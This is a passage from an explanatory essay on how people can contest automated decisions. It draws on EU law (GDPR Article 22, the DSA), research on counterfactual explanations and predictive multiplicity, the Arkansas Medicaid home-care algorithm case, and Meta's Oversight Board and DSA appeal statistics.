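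Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, describes a similar arrangement in the May draft. He regrets it because he considers the clarification the most useful part of the Commission's proposal, and because a recital does not bind as an article does. The draft also asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, to write guidelines on how Article 22 applies to profiling. Barczentewicz objects that this gives the regulators too much control over their own rules.

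The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The spring drafts may not match that position, because the governments changed other parts of the text in the meantime. For example, the May draft had moved a provision on using personal data for AI into a recital, but the privacy campaign group noyb complains in *AI* that the October text again has an article on the subject. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports the main changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22.

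The proposal cannot become law until the European Parliament adopts its own position and reaches a deal with the Council. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) notes that EU leaders had called for agreement by the end of 2026. This now looks very unlikely. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. For now, Article 22 applies as it did when the CJEU decided CK's case.

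### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Zerilli and co-authors objected in 2019 that people who demand transparent algorithms often apply a double standard, because human judges and officials are opaque too. Nobody can inspect the processes in their brains, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations constructed afterwards. Zerilli and co-authors concluded that we should expect from algorithms the kind of reasons we accept from people, not a complete account of how the algorithms work inside.

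Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) raise a related objection about institutions. As Huang and Grote summarise it, a right to an explanation would require much more transparency than we now expect from service industries, public policy or even good science. If so, we should either revise the right substantially or reject it. Otherwise we might get worse institutions. For example, a bank might give up an accurate model that it cannot explain and go back to less accurate clerks whom nobody asks to explain their decisions.

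The objection that AI is held to a double standard is serious only if the double standard makes things worse for people, including those who would have got a loan from the more accurate model. The double standard is not unfair to a machine, which has no claim to equal treatment.

The CJEU requires something close to what a competent loan officer would tell a customer, including the figures she used and what would have changed her mind. This standard largely avoids the objection from Zerilli and co-authors, because the court does not ask for a complete account of the model either, and says that such an account would not be good enough.

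Huang and Grote point out that counterfactuals take little computation and work with any kind of model, so the bank could provide them and keep its accurate model. In one respect, they are easier to get from a model than from a person. The bank can rerun its model with a salary of €2,600 and see whether the decision changes, whereas a loan officer who says she would have approved the loan at that salary is guessing about herself.

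Critics also worry that people could not use the explanations. Taylor argues that they may miss what made the difference to a decision, and Grote has argued elsewhere, with Paulo, that laypeople often lack the statistical knowledge to interpret them. Counterfactuals answer both criticisms fairly well. Under certain conditions they identify what made the difference, and understanding them takes a kind of reasoning that children develop between about five and twelve. The applicant, for example, can see that the bank has her salary wrong without understanding statistics.

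Existing law also has less of a double standard than the objection suggests. American lenders owe the same notice whoever made the decision. A platform in the EU owes its users a statement of reasons for removing a post, whether it relied on a moderator or a classifier. The clearest double standard is in the GDPR. Article 15(1)(h) would not have entitled CK to an explanation of a clerk's reasoning if he had turned her down at the phone company because he disliked her manner.

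Treating human and automated decisions differently can sometimes make sense, because the clerk's prejudices affect the customers he serves, while a fault in Dun & Bradstreet's system could affect the same person at every company that buys its scores. But this doesn't seem to justify denying CK a right to the clerk's reasons. She would have lost the same contract, and he could have explained the refusal in a sentence. For decisions as important as credit, the American approach of requiring reasons in both cases seems better than lowering the standard for machines. Requiring reasons would be excessive for minor decisions, and a ten-euro phone contract may be a borderline case.

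## What evidence can overturn a decision

A refused applicant can learn from a good statement of reasons how the lender reached its decision, but to have it reversed she has to show that it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues judge whether it was wrong by the lender's own standards, partly because most such disputes are negotiated out of court. A lender that ignores complaints about its principles may still reverse a decision if the applicant proves that the lender did not follow them.

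### Correct and incorrect decisions

Take a lender whose cutoff *τ* is 0.70. For each applicant, let *y* be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not, and let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with her features *x* repays. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions:

- The *normatively correct* decision is to approve if *y* = 1, that is, if she would in fact repay.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, that is, if her true features give her a better than 70% chance of repaying.
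- The *actual* decision is to approve if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the lender's model and *x̃* is the set of features it has on record.

"Normatively" refers only to the lender's own principle, which may be a bad one, and "epistemically" to what the evidence about her supports.

The lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay (*y*), so even a perfect model leads to some normatively incorrect decisions. Someone with a 95% chance of repaying may lose her job and default, and many people below the cutoff would have repaid. A decision can also be wrong because the model estimates the chance of repayment badly or because the applicant's record is inaccurate.

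Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision contestable if it differs from a correct one. They add two weaker levels of contestability for errors that affect people with features similar to the applicant's and may or may not affect the applicant. The table lists the grounds for reversal from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What has gone wrong | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Overlooked facts that settle the matter |
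| Epistemic contestability | The lender refused someone whose true features put her above the cutoff | Incorrect data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar | Counterfactuals and Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar, though the decision may be right | LIME |

### Why explanations of the model are not enough

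Software can explain a model's decision by testing how the output responds when the input changes. The legal scholars Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find mistakes by comparing such explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this on a set of 1,000 German loan records. One of their models refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Most people expect a larger loan to be harder to get, so they would suspect a fault. (This was a deliberately crude model. It was right 68% of the time, when approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time.)

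But the fault may have made no difference to this applicant, because perhaps the model should have refused both loans. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects three common kinds of explanation, even if the applicant's common sense is sound.

A counterfactual can conflict with the expectation that similar people receive the same decision. If two applicants should have received the same decision but didn't, the model has decided one of the cases wrongly, but it could be either. Suppose our applicant's true chance of repaying is 0.60 and the model estimates 0.66, while for someone who earns €50 more the true chance is 0.61 and the model estimates 0.71. The model rightly refuses our applicant and wrongly approves the other person. Any cutoff also separates some people who are almost identical, so a close counterfactual often doesn't indicate an error.

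LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights estimate whether each feature raises or lowers the score for people like her. If income has a negative weight, she may reasonably think that the model has income backwards, but the refusal can be right even if it does. Suppose the model estimates a 0.50 chance of repayment for her and 0.45 for someone who earns slightly more, when the true figures are 0.40 and 0.42. Both estimates are too high and the model ranks the two people in the wrong order, but it is right to refuse them both because their true chances are too low. A negative weight can also be correct, since very high incomes sometimes come from irregular self-employment, which makes repayment less certain.

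An Anchor is a set of conditions that practically guarantees the model's decision for people similar to the applicant. In the German data, a certain current-account status together with a loan period of more than 31 months was enough for refusal, and the model refused all 83 past applicants who met these conditions. A refused applicant might object that good savings should be enough to get a loan of that length.

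The result for Anchors is narrower than it appears. In the example that Freiesleben and colleagues use to prove it, the person does not meet the conditions of the common-sense rule. If a refused applicant did meet them and the rule had no exceptions, the refusal would be wrong, and she would not need an Anchor to show it. Her difficulty is that rules of thumb about credit nearly always have exceptions. For example, large debts can outweigh good savings.

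Almost every model is wrong about somebody, so an error in a similar case does not justify reversing a decision, though it may justify reviewing it. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, for evidence that is enough to start a review, from an overturn standard, for evidence that is enough to reverse the decision. They use the lower, triggering standard to define contestability as having information that one can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The German applicant who should have asked for more money seems to meet this standard easily.

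### Incorrect data

Our applicant scores 0.66, below the cutoff of 0.70. The lender has recorded her income wrongly, and when it enters the correct figure, the same model gives 0.74. By the lender's own rule, it should approve the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof assumes that the model itself is correct, but the lender can't reasonably dispute that assumption, because it relied on the model to refuse her.

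The correction has to raise her score over the cutoff. If her score rose only to 0.69, the lender would still have no reason to reverse its decision, even though she had found a real mistake. She also has to prove that the record is wrong. This is easy when a payslip shows the true figure, but harder when the lender has collected court records about another person with the same name, which sometimes happens.

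To find such mistakes, she needs to see her data and have the model rerun with different values. A counterfactual alone can miss them, as it would have missed the mistyped salary in the earlier example. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debt is supposedly too high relative to her income. The cause could be a typing error, outdated figures or a wrong formula for the ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned the ratio and gave a limit she knew she already met. Huang and Grote sensibly suggest the bank confirm its record with her instead. It should show her the calculated ratio as well as her income and debts, since otherwise she would miss an error in the formula.

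Small discrepancies can cause serious harm. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) warns that people can lose benefits they are entitled to because they reported slightly different incomes on separate applications.

### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose the applicant cannot prove her income, so the lender leaves the figure on record unchanged. The lender then trains nine more models that are as accurate as the one it already uses. Of the ten, six would approve her loan and four, including the one in use, would refuse it. She can reasonably ask why her loan should depend on which of the ten the lender happened to choose.

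Equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that any model that makes mistakes could have made the same number of mistakes about different people. Two models that each decide 90 out of 100 cases correctly could disagree about as many as 20 people. Some of the choices that determine which model is used reflect knowledge of lending, but others are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training.

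Freiesleben and colleagues show that disagreement sets a minimum on the chance of error. The epistemically correct decision about the applicant is either to approve or to refuse. If it is to approve, the four refusing models are wrong, and if it is to refuse, the six approving models are wrong. Either way, at least four of the ten are wrong about her. In symbols, if a share *a* of the possible models would approve her, a model drawn at random decides her case wrongly with a probability of at least

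min(*a*, 1 − *a*),

which here is min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4. The calculation assumes that the data are accurate, so the lender should check them first. A small set of models also tends to understate the minimum.

This figure measures how far her result depends on the choice of model, not the probability that the lender wrongly refused her. If nine of the ten models had approved her and only the lender's had refused, her complaint would look stronger, yet the figure would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. She also cannot treat the six approvals as a vote in her favour, because models trained on the same records can make the same mistake. And if the lender's model had been one of the six, the same disagreement would have cast equal doubt on her approval.

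Freiesleben and colleagues treat disagreement between models as evidence that can warrant reversing a decision, unless the lender has a good reason to prefer its own model. Disagreement alone seems better suited to the standard for triggering a review. The lender should have someone examine the case, and should not defend the refusal merely by citing its model's overall accuracy.

A reviewer would want to know the scores as well as the count. If all ten scores lie between 0.66 and 0.74, the models consistently rate the applicant as a borderline case, and the lender has to decide how to treat such cases. If the scores range from 0.30 to 0.95, the models have learned little about people like her, and the lender should find out more before deciding.

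The result also depends on which models count as equally good. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) counts every model whose error rate is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's, and notes that the right tolerance depends on the application. A lender that wanted to hide disagreement could choose a very small tolerance. Freiesleben and colleagues instead require the models to come from the same selection process, and they want the lender to draw these models at random, without regard to the applicant's features. This would also stop an applicant from searching for a model that favours her.

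*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) says that listing every eligible model is generally intractable, and that multiplicity is widespread where outcomes are hard to predict, as with reoffending. Frohnapfel and colleagues think it can be enough for the developer to approximate the list by retraining the model with different settings or slightly different data. They propose that developers tell the institutions using the model how much the retrained versions disagree about individual cases, so that people can examine the doubtful ones. This would matter most to applicants near the cutoff. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research showing that predictions vary most there, and that the variation disproportionately affects minority groups.

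Training extra models costs money, and Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that each would have to meet the same standards of fairness as the first. They reply that if an institution cannot give people what they need to contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate them. This is persuasive for mortgages and benefits but less so for small loans, which a lender might stop offering because of the cost.

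### Facts that the model never considered

The applicant's data may be accurate and every model may agree, and the refusal can still be a mistake because something important is not among the features. Suppose she has savings at another bank that exceed the loan, and offers them as security. The lender's form has no space for this. Given only her recorded features *x*, her chance of repaying is 0.66, but given *x* and the savings *e*, it is well above 0.70:

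*p*(*x*) ≤ *τ*, but *p*(*x*, *e*) > *τ*.

Freiesleben and colleagues call *e* overruling evidence. They rely on the principle of total evidence, according to which people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating. The student can produce earlier drafts and handwritten notes, and the professor takes them into account, whereas a model with a fixed set of features cannot consider evidence outside those features.

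They also offer a proof that, if the estimates are ideal, better-informed decisions include no more normatively incorrect ones on average. But this holds in general only for a cutoff of 0.5. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, and 200 applicants each seem to have a 75% chance. The lender approves them all and 50 default. A new fact then shows that 100 of them have a 65% chance and the other 100 an 85% chance. The lender now refuses the first group, 65 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 15 of whom default. Its incorrect decisions have risen from 50 to 80. Still, the lender is better off by its own standard, because a cutoff of 0.70 implies that it considers a default more than twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. The argument for considering new facts therefore still holds, as long as one weighs the mistakes as the cutoff implies.

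The lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so somebody has to judge how much it matters. Applicants also tend to present only the facts that help them, but the principle requires considering all the facts, so the lender should be free to ask, for instance, whether an applicant has already promised the same savings to another creditor.

Sometimes a new fact undermines the reason for a prediction without showing that the prediction is wrong. Huang and Grote imagine that a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is a vegan, and vegans often get too little iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. But thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction may still be true. If he wants the hospital to reverse it, he needs evidence about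 his actual risk of fatigue.

### Letting people ask their own questions

Several of these checks require someone to choose what to test. If the lender chooses for the applicant, it can pick whichever true explanation suits it best. Huang and Grote, who treat contesting as adversarial, think lenders often have an incentive to do this because a mistake may expose them to legal claims. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the correct answer, but admit that this isn't true of many real disputes.

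Discrimination is the clearest example. Suppose software rejects a job applicant, Kenji. The smallest change that would have reversed the decision is one more year of experience, but he would also have got the job if he had been white. An employer that reports only the smallest change gives him useful advice but hides his best ground for complaint. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on any counterfactual that shows the software treated him differently because of something it should not have considered.

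Testing for discrimination can take many questions. A model might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test changes to the characteristics in combination as well as singly. With *n* characteristics, each having one alternative, there are 2^*n* − 1 possible changes to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 31 for five.

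A model's answers about what would have changed a decision may also mean little without knowledge of the person. Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. A model could confirm that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness lowered his score and did not affect his work. He could support this with reports from earlier jobs. Another applicant with the same score might have no such reports, so the same answer would help only one of them.

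Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Behm could ask what would have happened with a higher personality score, and then test a different suspicion. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement called what-if access. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues for "counterfactual interrogation rights", so that people could generate evidence for an appeal before they hire a lawyer or file a lawsuit.

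The number of questions has to be limited because someone who could ask endlessly could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. The person then has to choose whether to test her most plausible suspicion first or ask about different kinds of error. Many people would not know where to start, just as a patient with a headache may not know which of her habits matter. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes could help people choose. They admit that providing counterfactuals would then take far more resources than supporters hoped.

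Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions to see whether people with access to evidence succeed more often. Of the 109 resolved cases in which people obtained at least some evidence about the system, 101 succeeded. Only one of the 11 resolved cases without such evidence did. Stewart rightly warns that these figures do not show that access causes success, because people with strong cases are more likely to sue and to obtain evidence. The coding adds to this problem by counting people in borderline cases as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People who can do that probably have better cases anyway.

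In one successful case, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law won a $365,000 settlement in 2023 from iTutorGroup, whose software filtered out older applicants. The agency found the pattern by comparing the results of many people. If a rejected applicant had been able to rerun the software with only her age changed, she might have found it with that single test.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

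Arkansas pays for home care for elderly and disabled people through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person needed. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says it began calculating the hours in January 2016 with a new tool, which sorted people into categories by their answers in an assessment. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes the case of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move. The tool cut his care from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the lawyers who fought the cuts, about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the home care programme faced reductions.

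Ledgerwood could reasonably expect the same hours for the same condition, but this did not show which figure was wrong. The state maintained that the nurses' decisions had been arbitrary and that the new method was more objective.

The mistakes came out because of a lawsuit. Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, sued the department in federal court. During the trial, her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries, whose organisation had designed the method, to work out her category from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the department had used the wrong calculation, and it agreed to restore her hours. The company that supplied the software had used a version that took no account of diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly gave them too few hours. (Fries does not consider the diabetes version an error,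 since New York uses it too.)

The software was doing the wrong calculation, which an expert discovered by checking Jacobs's case. This error does not quite fit any of the three kinds of evidence. Her data may have been accurate, nobody had trained rival models, and nobody had overlooked a fact about her. For systems that apply a fixed formula, institutions should therefore also provide a worked calculation that the person or her adviser can repeat.

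Questioning the tool might also have helped. Someone with diabetes could have asked whether her hours would change if she did not have it. If the answer was no, she would have had reason to suspect that the software ignored her condition. A standard counterfactual could not have revealed this, because it shows only changes that alter the result. She would still have needed to know that diabetes was supposed to count, and even then it might have counted only in combination with other conditions.

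A state case worker might not have been able to tell her. De Liban told Axios that for more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked. He also says that of 196 people who had appealed at one point, only nine won, most on procedural grounds.

In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas agreed with Jacobs that the department had failed to give proper notice of the cuts, but rejected her claim that it had no ascertainable standards for deciding people's hours. Arkansas Online's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that she died at 90, eleven days after the judge ruled for her.

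### Challenges to the rule itself

Seven other people sued in a state court over how the department had adopted the tool. In May 2018 the court ruled that the department had not told the public enough about the change, and barred it from using the tool for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. None of the seven had to prove that the tool had miscalculated their hours. The ruling also protected people whose hours the tool had calculated as intended.

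Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out challenges of this kind. They hold an institution to its own principles and cutoff, and take both as given. If our applicant's true probability were 0.66, she could not use their framework to argue that a cutoff of 0.70 is too cautious, or that the lender should give more weight to people's need for credit. Similarly, a student who used AI in an exam could not appeal to the framework to argue that the school should allow AI.

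Under the framework, a decision can also be epistemically correct but unjust. Suppose employers have long refused to promote women, so women earn less and miss more loan payments. A model could perfectly estimate their chances of repaying and still carry the effects of that discrimination into lending. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this and say people can contest such decisions on ethical grounds, which other researchers already study.

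Faults in the model as a whole are also hard for one person to prove. Brown and colleagues describe a case about a similar home-care tool in Idaho, in which the judge found that the state had built the tool from a small, unrepresentative data set. No claimant could have discovered this from her own record, and the state did not even let people see their whole completed assessment form.

Even excellent evidence cannot overturn a decision if the law does not recognise the complaint. In six of Stewart's cases, people sued online platforms and had full access to evidence about the algorithm. They lost all six because a US law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability. Six cases are too few to support a general conclusion.

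### Decisions with no later fact to check

The definitions work well for loans because lenders can observe whether borrowers repay. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but it can see how often similar borrowers do. Arkansas had nothing quite like this to check its care decisions against. How many hours of care a person should receive depends partly on how much the state is willing to spend, and no later event reveals the correct number.

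Content moderation often has the same problem. If Bluesky labels an angry comment about a bus timetable as rude, no later event will show whether it was rude. There may be no value of *y* for the normatively correct decision to match. The proof that at least four of ten models are wrong assumes one correct answer, but two models that disagree about the comment may both have applied a vague rule reasonably.

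Factual errors can still be decisive. If a platform's software mistakes a breastfeeding photograph for pornography, the mother can point to what the photograph shows. If somebody repeats a slur to report that a stranger shouted it at him, the surrounding conversation may be exactly the kind of overlooked fact that settles the matter. These are incorrect data and overruling evidence in all but name, and they need no estimate of probability. (When the decision-maker is a language model, rerunning it with altered facts raises further difficulties about what the answers show.)

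The person who posted the bus timetable comment has no such fact. He can argue only that the platform should read "constructive purpose" more generously, or that it left similar comments alone. To answer him, the platform has to decide what the clause means and then apply that reading to other people's comments.

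## Appeals and human review

The resident who complained about the bus timetable needs someone to hear his argument about what "constructive purpose" means. The refused applicant needs someone who can approve the loan to look at the payslip showing her real salary. Institutions usually meet both needs through an appeal.

### The parts of an appeal

Suppose a platform mistakes a mother's breastfeeding photograph for pornography and closes her account. To get it back, she first needs a notice telling her that the account is closed, which rule the platform applied, and how and by when she can appeal. She may never see this notice if the platform sends it to the account she can no longer open.

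A user who appeals a platform's decision also needs access to the evidence. If she has posted 3,000 photographs and the platform mentions only "adult nudity", she cannot tell which one to defend. Once she knows, she needs a chance to explain what the photograph shows, which a button marked "request review" doesn't give her.

Someone with the time to consider the mother's answer and the power to reverse the decision then has to read it. Reviewers who see only the classifier's verdict, or whose employer judges them by how many cases they close, may formally have this power but hardly ever use it. If the reviewer agrees with the mother, the platform should restore her account and delete the penalty from her record, or it will punish her more harshly the next time it makes a mistake. Even this full remedy may come too late if she sells things through the account and the appeal takes four months.

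The platform should also correct the rule or the software. If its classifier generally mistakes breastfeeding for pornography, many other mothers have lost photographs or accounts, and most of them won't appeal. If the platform helps only the mothers who appeal, it will keep making the same mistake.

Some cases end before anyone considers the merits of an appeal. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* describes a woman whose case Meta's AI closed without letting her appeal.

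### The Oversight Board's first account case

Meta's Oversight Board used to rule only on individual pieces of content. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published in June, was its first decision on a permanently disabled account, which was on Instagram and had more than 70,000 followers.

Meta sent the Board five of its posts. Two showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist, and a third called her a "whore". Another used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The last showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport, claimed they belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation.

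Meta normally counts strikes, which expire after a year, and disables an account that collects too many. It can also disable an account after a single post if it considers the violation egregious. This account had not quite reached the strike limit, so Meta relied mainly on the threats.

The Oversight Board upheld the ban. It judged that the bullseyes were credible threats to shoot the journalist and encouraged others to do so. It found no sign that they were figurative, and neither post added anything to public debate that might have justified leaving it up. Meta had restricted the man's account ten times, each time stopping him from broadcasting live, but the penalties had not changed his behaviour. The Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe.

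This seems right, although the Board, ruling on a case Meta had referred itself, received a statement from the journalist but none from the man it was ruling against. He could probably have said little to defend posts this explicit, but in a closer case the banned person's account of what he meant could easily decide the outcome.

### What was wrong with Meta's process

The Oversight Board was much more critical of how Meta reached its decision. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist had complained to people she knew at the company, who had to escalate her complaints twice. Someone without such contacts would not have had the threats reviewed. The Board also said the delay was unfair to the account holder, because earlier action might have taught him to behave better. That is less convincing, given how many warnings he had ignored.

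Meta's rules were also hard to follow. They were spread over several pages, and two of them disagreed on whether a user could lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes or ten. Meta did not publish the full list of penalties for Instagram accounts. The only temporary restriction it used there was to stop people broadcasting live, which users with fewer than 1,000 followers cannot do anyway. Meta therefore had no penalty there between a restriction many people would not notice and permanent loss of the account. The Board suggests making accounts read-only temporarily.

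Staff who decided whether a violation was egregious had little guidance beyond broad factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board worries that two reviewers could reach different results on the same facts, and asks for more detailed criteria that still let reviewers consider context.

More than 750 public comments met the Oversight Board's terms, and most came from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or believed the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others had lost their accounts after strangers broke into them. People reported that they could not appeal, that Meta rejected their appeals within moments, or that they could not download their own photographs. Some had opened a new account to pay for Meta's verified service, which advertises round-the-clock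 support, but got no useful help. One commenter on the Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) had lost an account more than 15 years old after copyright complaints.

These people chose to comment, so their stories do not show how common such mistakes are. The Board could not check each story, but they match the complaints its members have received since 2020. Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for entirely legitimate reasons. At that scale, even a very low error rate would mean that a great many people are wrongly banned.

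### The Board's advice and Meta's response

The Oversight Board accepts the use of AI in appeals but objects to running "the same decision through the same automated process" and expecting a different result. It wants platforms to let users give written reasons, to use AI to make reviews more thorough, and to prioritize human review in "edge cases". It considers this especially important when a single violation leads to a ban. It also wants users to be told what part automation played, and to still be able to see the reasons and appeal after losing their account.

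But somebody has to identify the edge cases. If a classifier is 99% confident that a family photograph shows child abuse, the platform may not treat the photograph as an edge case. A severe penalty together with a specific objection from the user would be a better trigger for human review than the classifier's uncertainty.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued these points as guiding principles for the industry and made no formal recommendations. On its page about the case, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta had promised to implement the decision, but the decision approved what Meta had already done, so there was nothing to implement. WMAR 2 News later reported that Meta had not yet formally responded and that the Board's process gave it 60 days to do so. But a deadline meant for recommendations may not apply to principles. This is a weakness of the pilot, because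 Meta can most easily avoid answering the most useful parts of the decision.

McConnell mentions an AI assistant that Meta launched earlier this year to help users see why the company removed their content and what they can do about it. The assistant improves notice but does not give users an independent review.

### Complaints to the platform under the DSA

EU law already requires some of what the Board asks for. Under Article 20 of the DSA, online platforms, apart from those run by small firms, must let users complain free of charge about decisions to remove or demote content, cut off payments or suspend an account. Users have at least six months to complain. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it must give reasons for its answer. Qualified staff must supervise decisions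 on complaints, and the platform may not fully automate them.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which had reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that adds up the platforms' own reports, gives a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when platforms wholly or partly reversed 39.1% of the decisions for which they disclosed an outcome (17.7 million of 45.3 million). TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total.

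Cost alone does not seem to justify leaving people out of the review of complaints. The 45.3 million complaints made in half a year come to about 250,000 a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would occupy roughly 1,000 people working eight hours a day, spread across some of the richest companies in the world. Two minutes is enough to recognise a breastfeeding photograph, but not to understand a long quarrel between two users. The law may not require people to review every complaint anyway, because staff could arguably "supervise" a system without reading each one.

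Article 20 is also of little use to someone who cannot explain her side. In October 2025, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). Meta has since made commitments on its reporting tools and complaint handling, which the Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) considers the improvements superficial and points out that they do not solve the problem of unjustified account bans.

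### Disputes before an outside body

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute with a platform to any body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body should normally decide within 90 days. The platform has to cooperate in good faith, but the body cannot force it to comply with the decision. There are now eleven such bodies, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). All of them are free for users, and the platform pays the fees regardless of who wins.

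One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes more than 10,200 decisions made in the year to March 2026, which took 65 days on average. The centre's reviewers ask the platform for the disputed content and check whether the platform's decision followed its own policies. They also take human rights into account.

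| Type of review | Period | Decisions | Reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform | Since the DSA applied, to early 2026 | 165 million | 30% | European Commission |
| Complaint to the platform | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1%, including partial reversals | *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* |
| All outside bodies, disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases | European Commission |
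| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | About 2,900 | 59% | Appeals Centre Europe |

The reversal rates cover only decisions that somebody challenged, so they are not error rates. Still, users who persist win often enough to make an appeal worthwhile. In one case, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, as the rules require. The reviewers agreed, and Meta restored the picture about three months after the complaint.

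Appeals Centre Europe saw the content in only 28% of its decisions. In the other 72%, the platform did not supply it and the body found for the user by default. If these default decisions counted as reversals, the reversal rate would be 88%. But the body makes default decisions without assessing whether the platform was right, and because these decisions aren't binding, the user may never get her account back.

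People who have lost an account are the worst affected. By March 2026, the body had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but had obtained the content and reviewed the decision in fewer than 150. Sometimes the platform could not find the post that had triggered the ban, and sometimes it sent only the user's short profile biography. When reviewers saw the evidence, they sided with the platform about two-thirds of the time.

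YouTube told Courthouse News that it would not share user data until Appeals Centre Europe had put privacy safeguards in place and signed a data-sharing agreement. Privacy is a reasonable concern in general, since an account may contain messages from other people. But a platform can hardly invoke a user's privacy against her when she has asked someone to look at her own post. (YouTube has since sent the body some content.)

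Sullivan and colleagues think the fees reward quantity over quality. A body earns more by attracting more disputes, and users choose which body to use, so each body has some reason to gain a reputation for siding with users. Appeals Centre Europe's record on suspended accounts doesn't fit this pattern, though it is a small sample from one body. The platform's incentives seem a bigger problem. It pays the fee whatever happens and can ignore a default decision, so it gains little by finding the evidence.

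A regulator could require the platform to restore an account if the platform fails to supply the evidence within 30 days. The rule would need an exception for cases involving credible threats or child abuse, since a clerical failure could otherwise return an account to someone dangerous. In those cases, the regulator could fine the platform instead.

### Whether appeals make decisions seem fairer

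Institutions might hope that an appeal will at least make people more willing to accept a decision. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reports interviewing 1,575 Chicago residents, and 804 of them again a year later. Their views on whether the police and courts were legitimate depended more on whether these authorities had treated them fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted.

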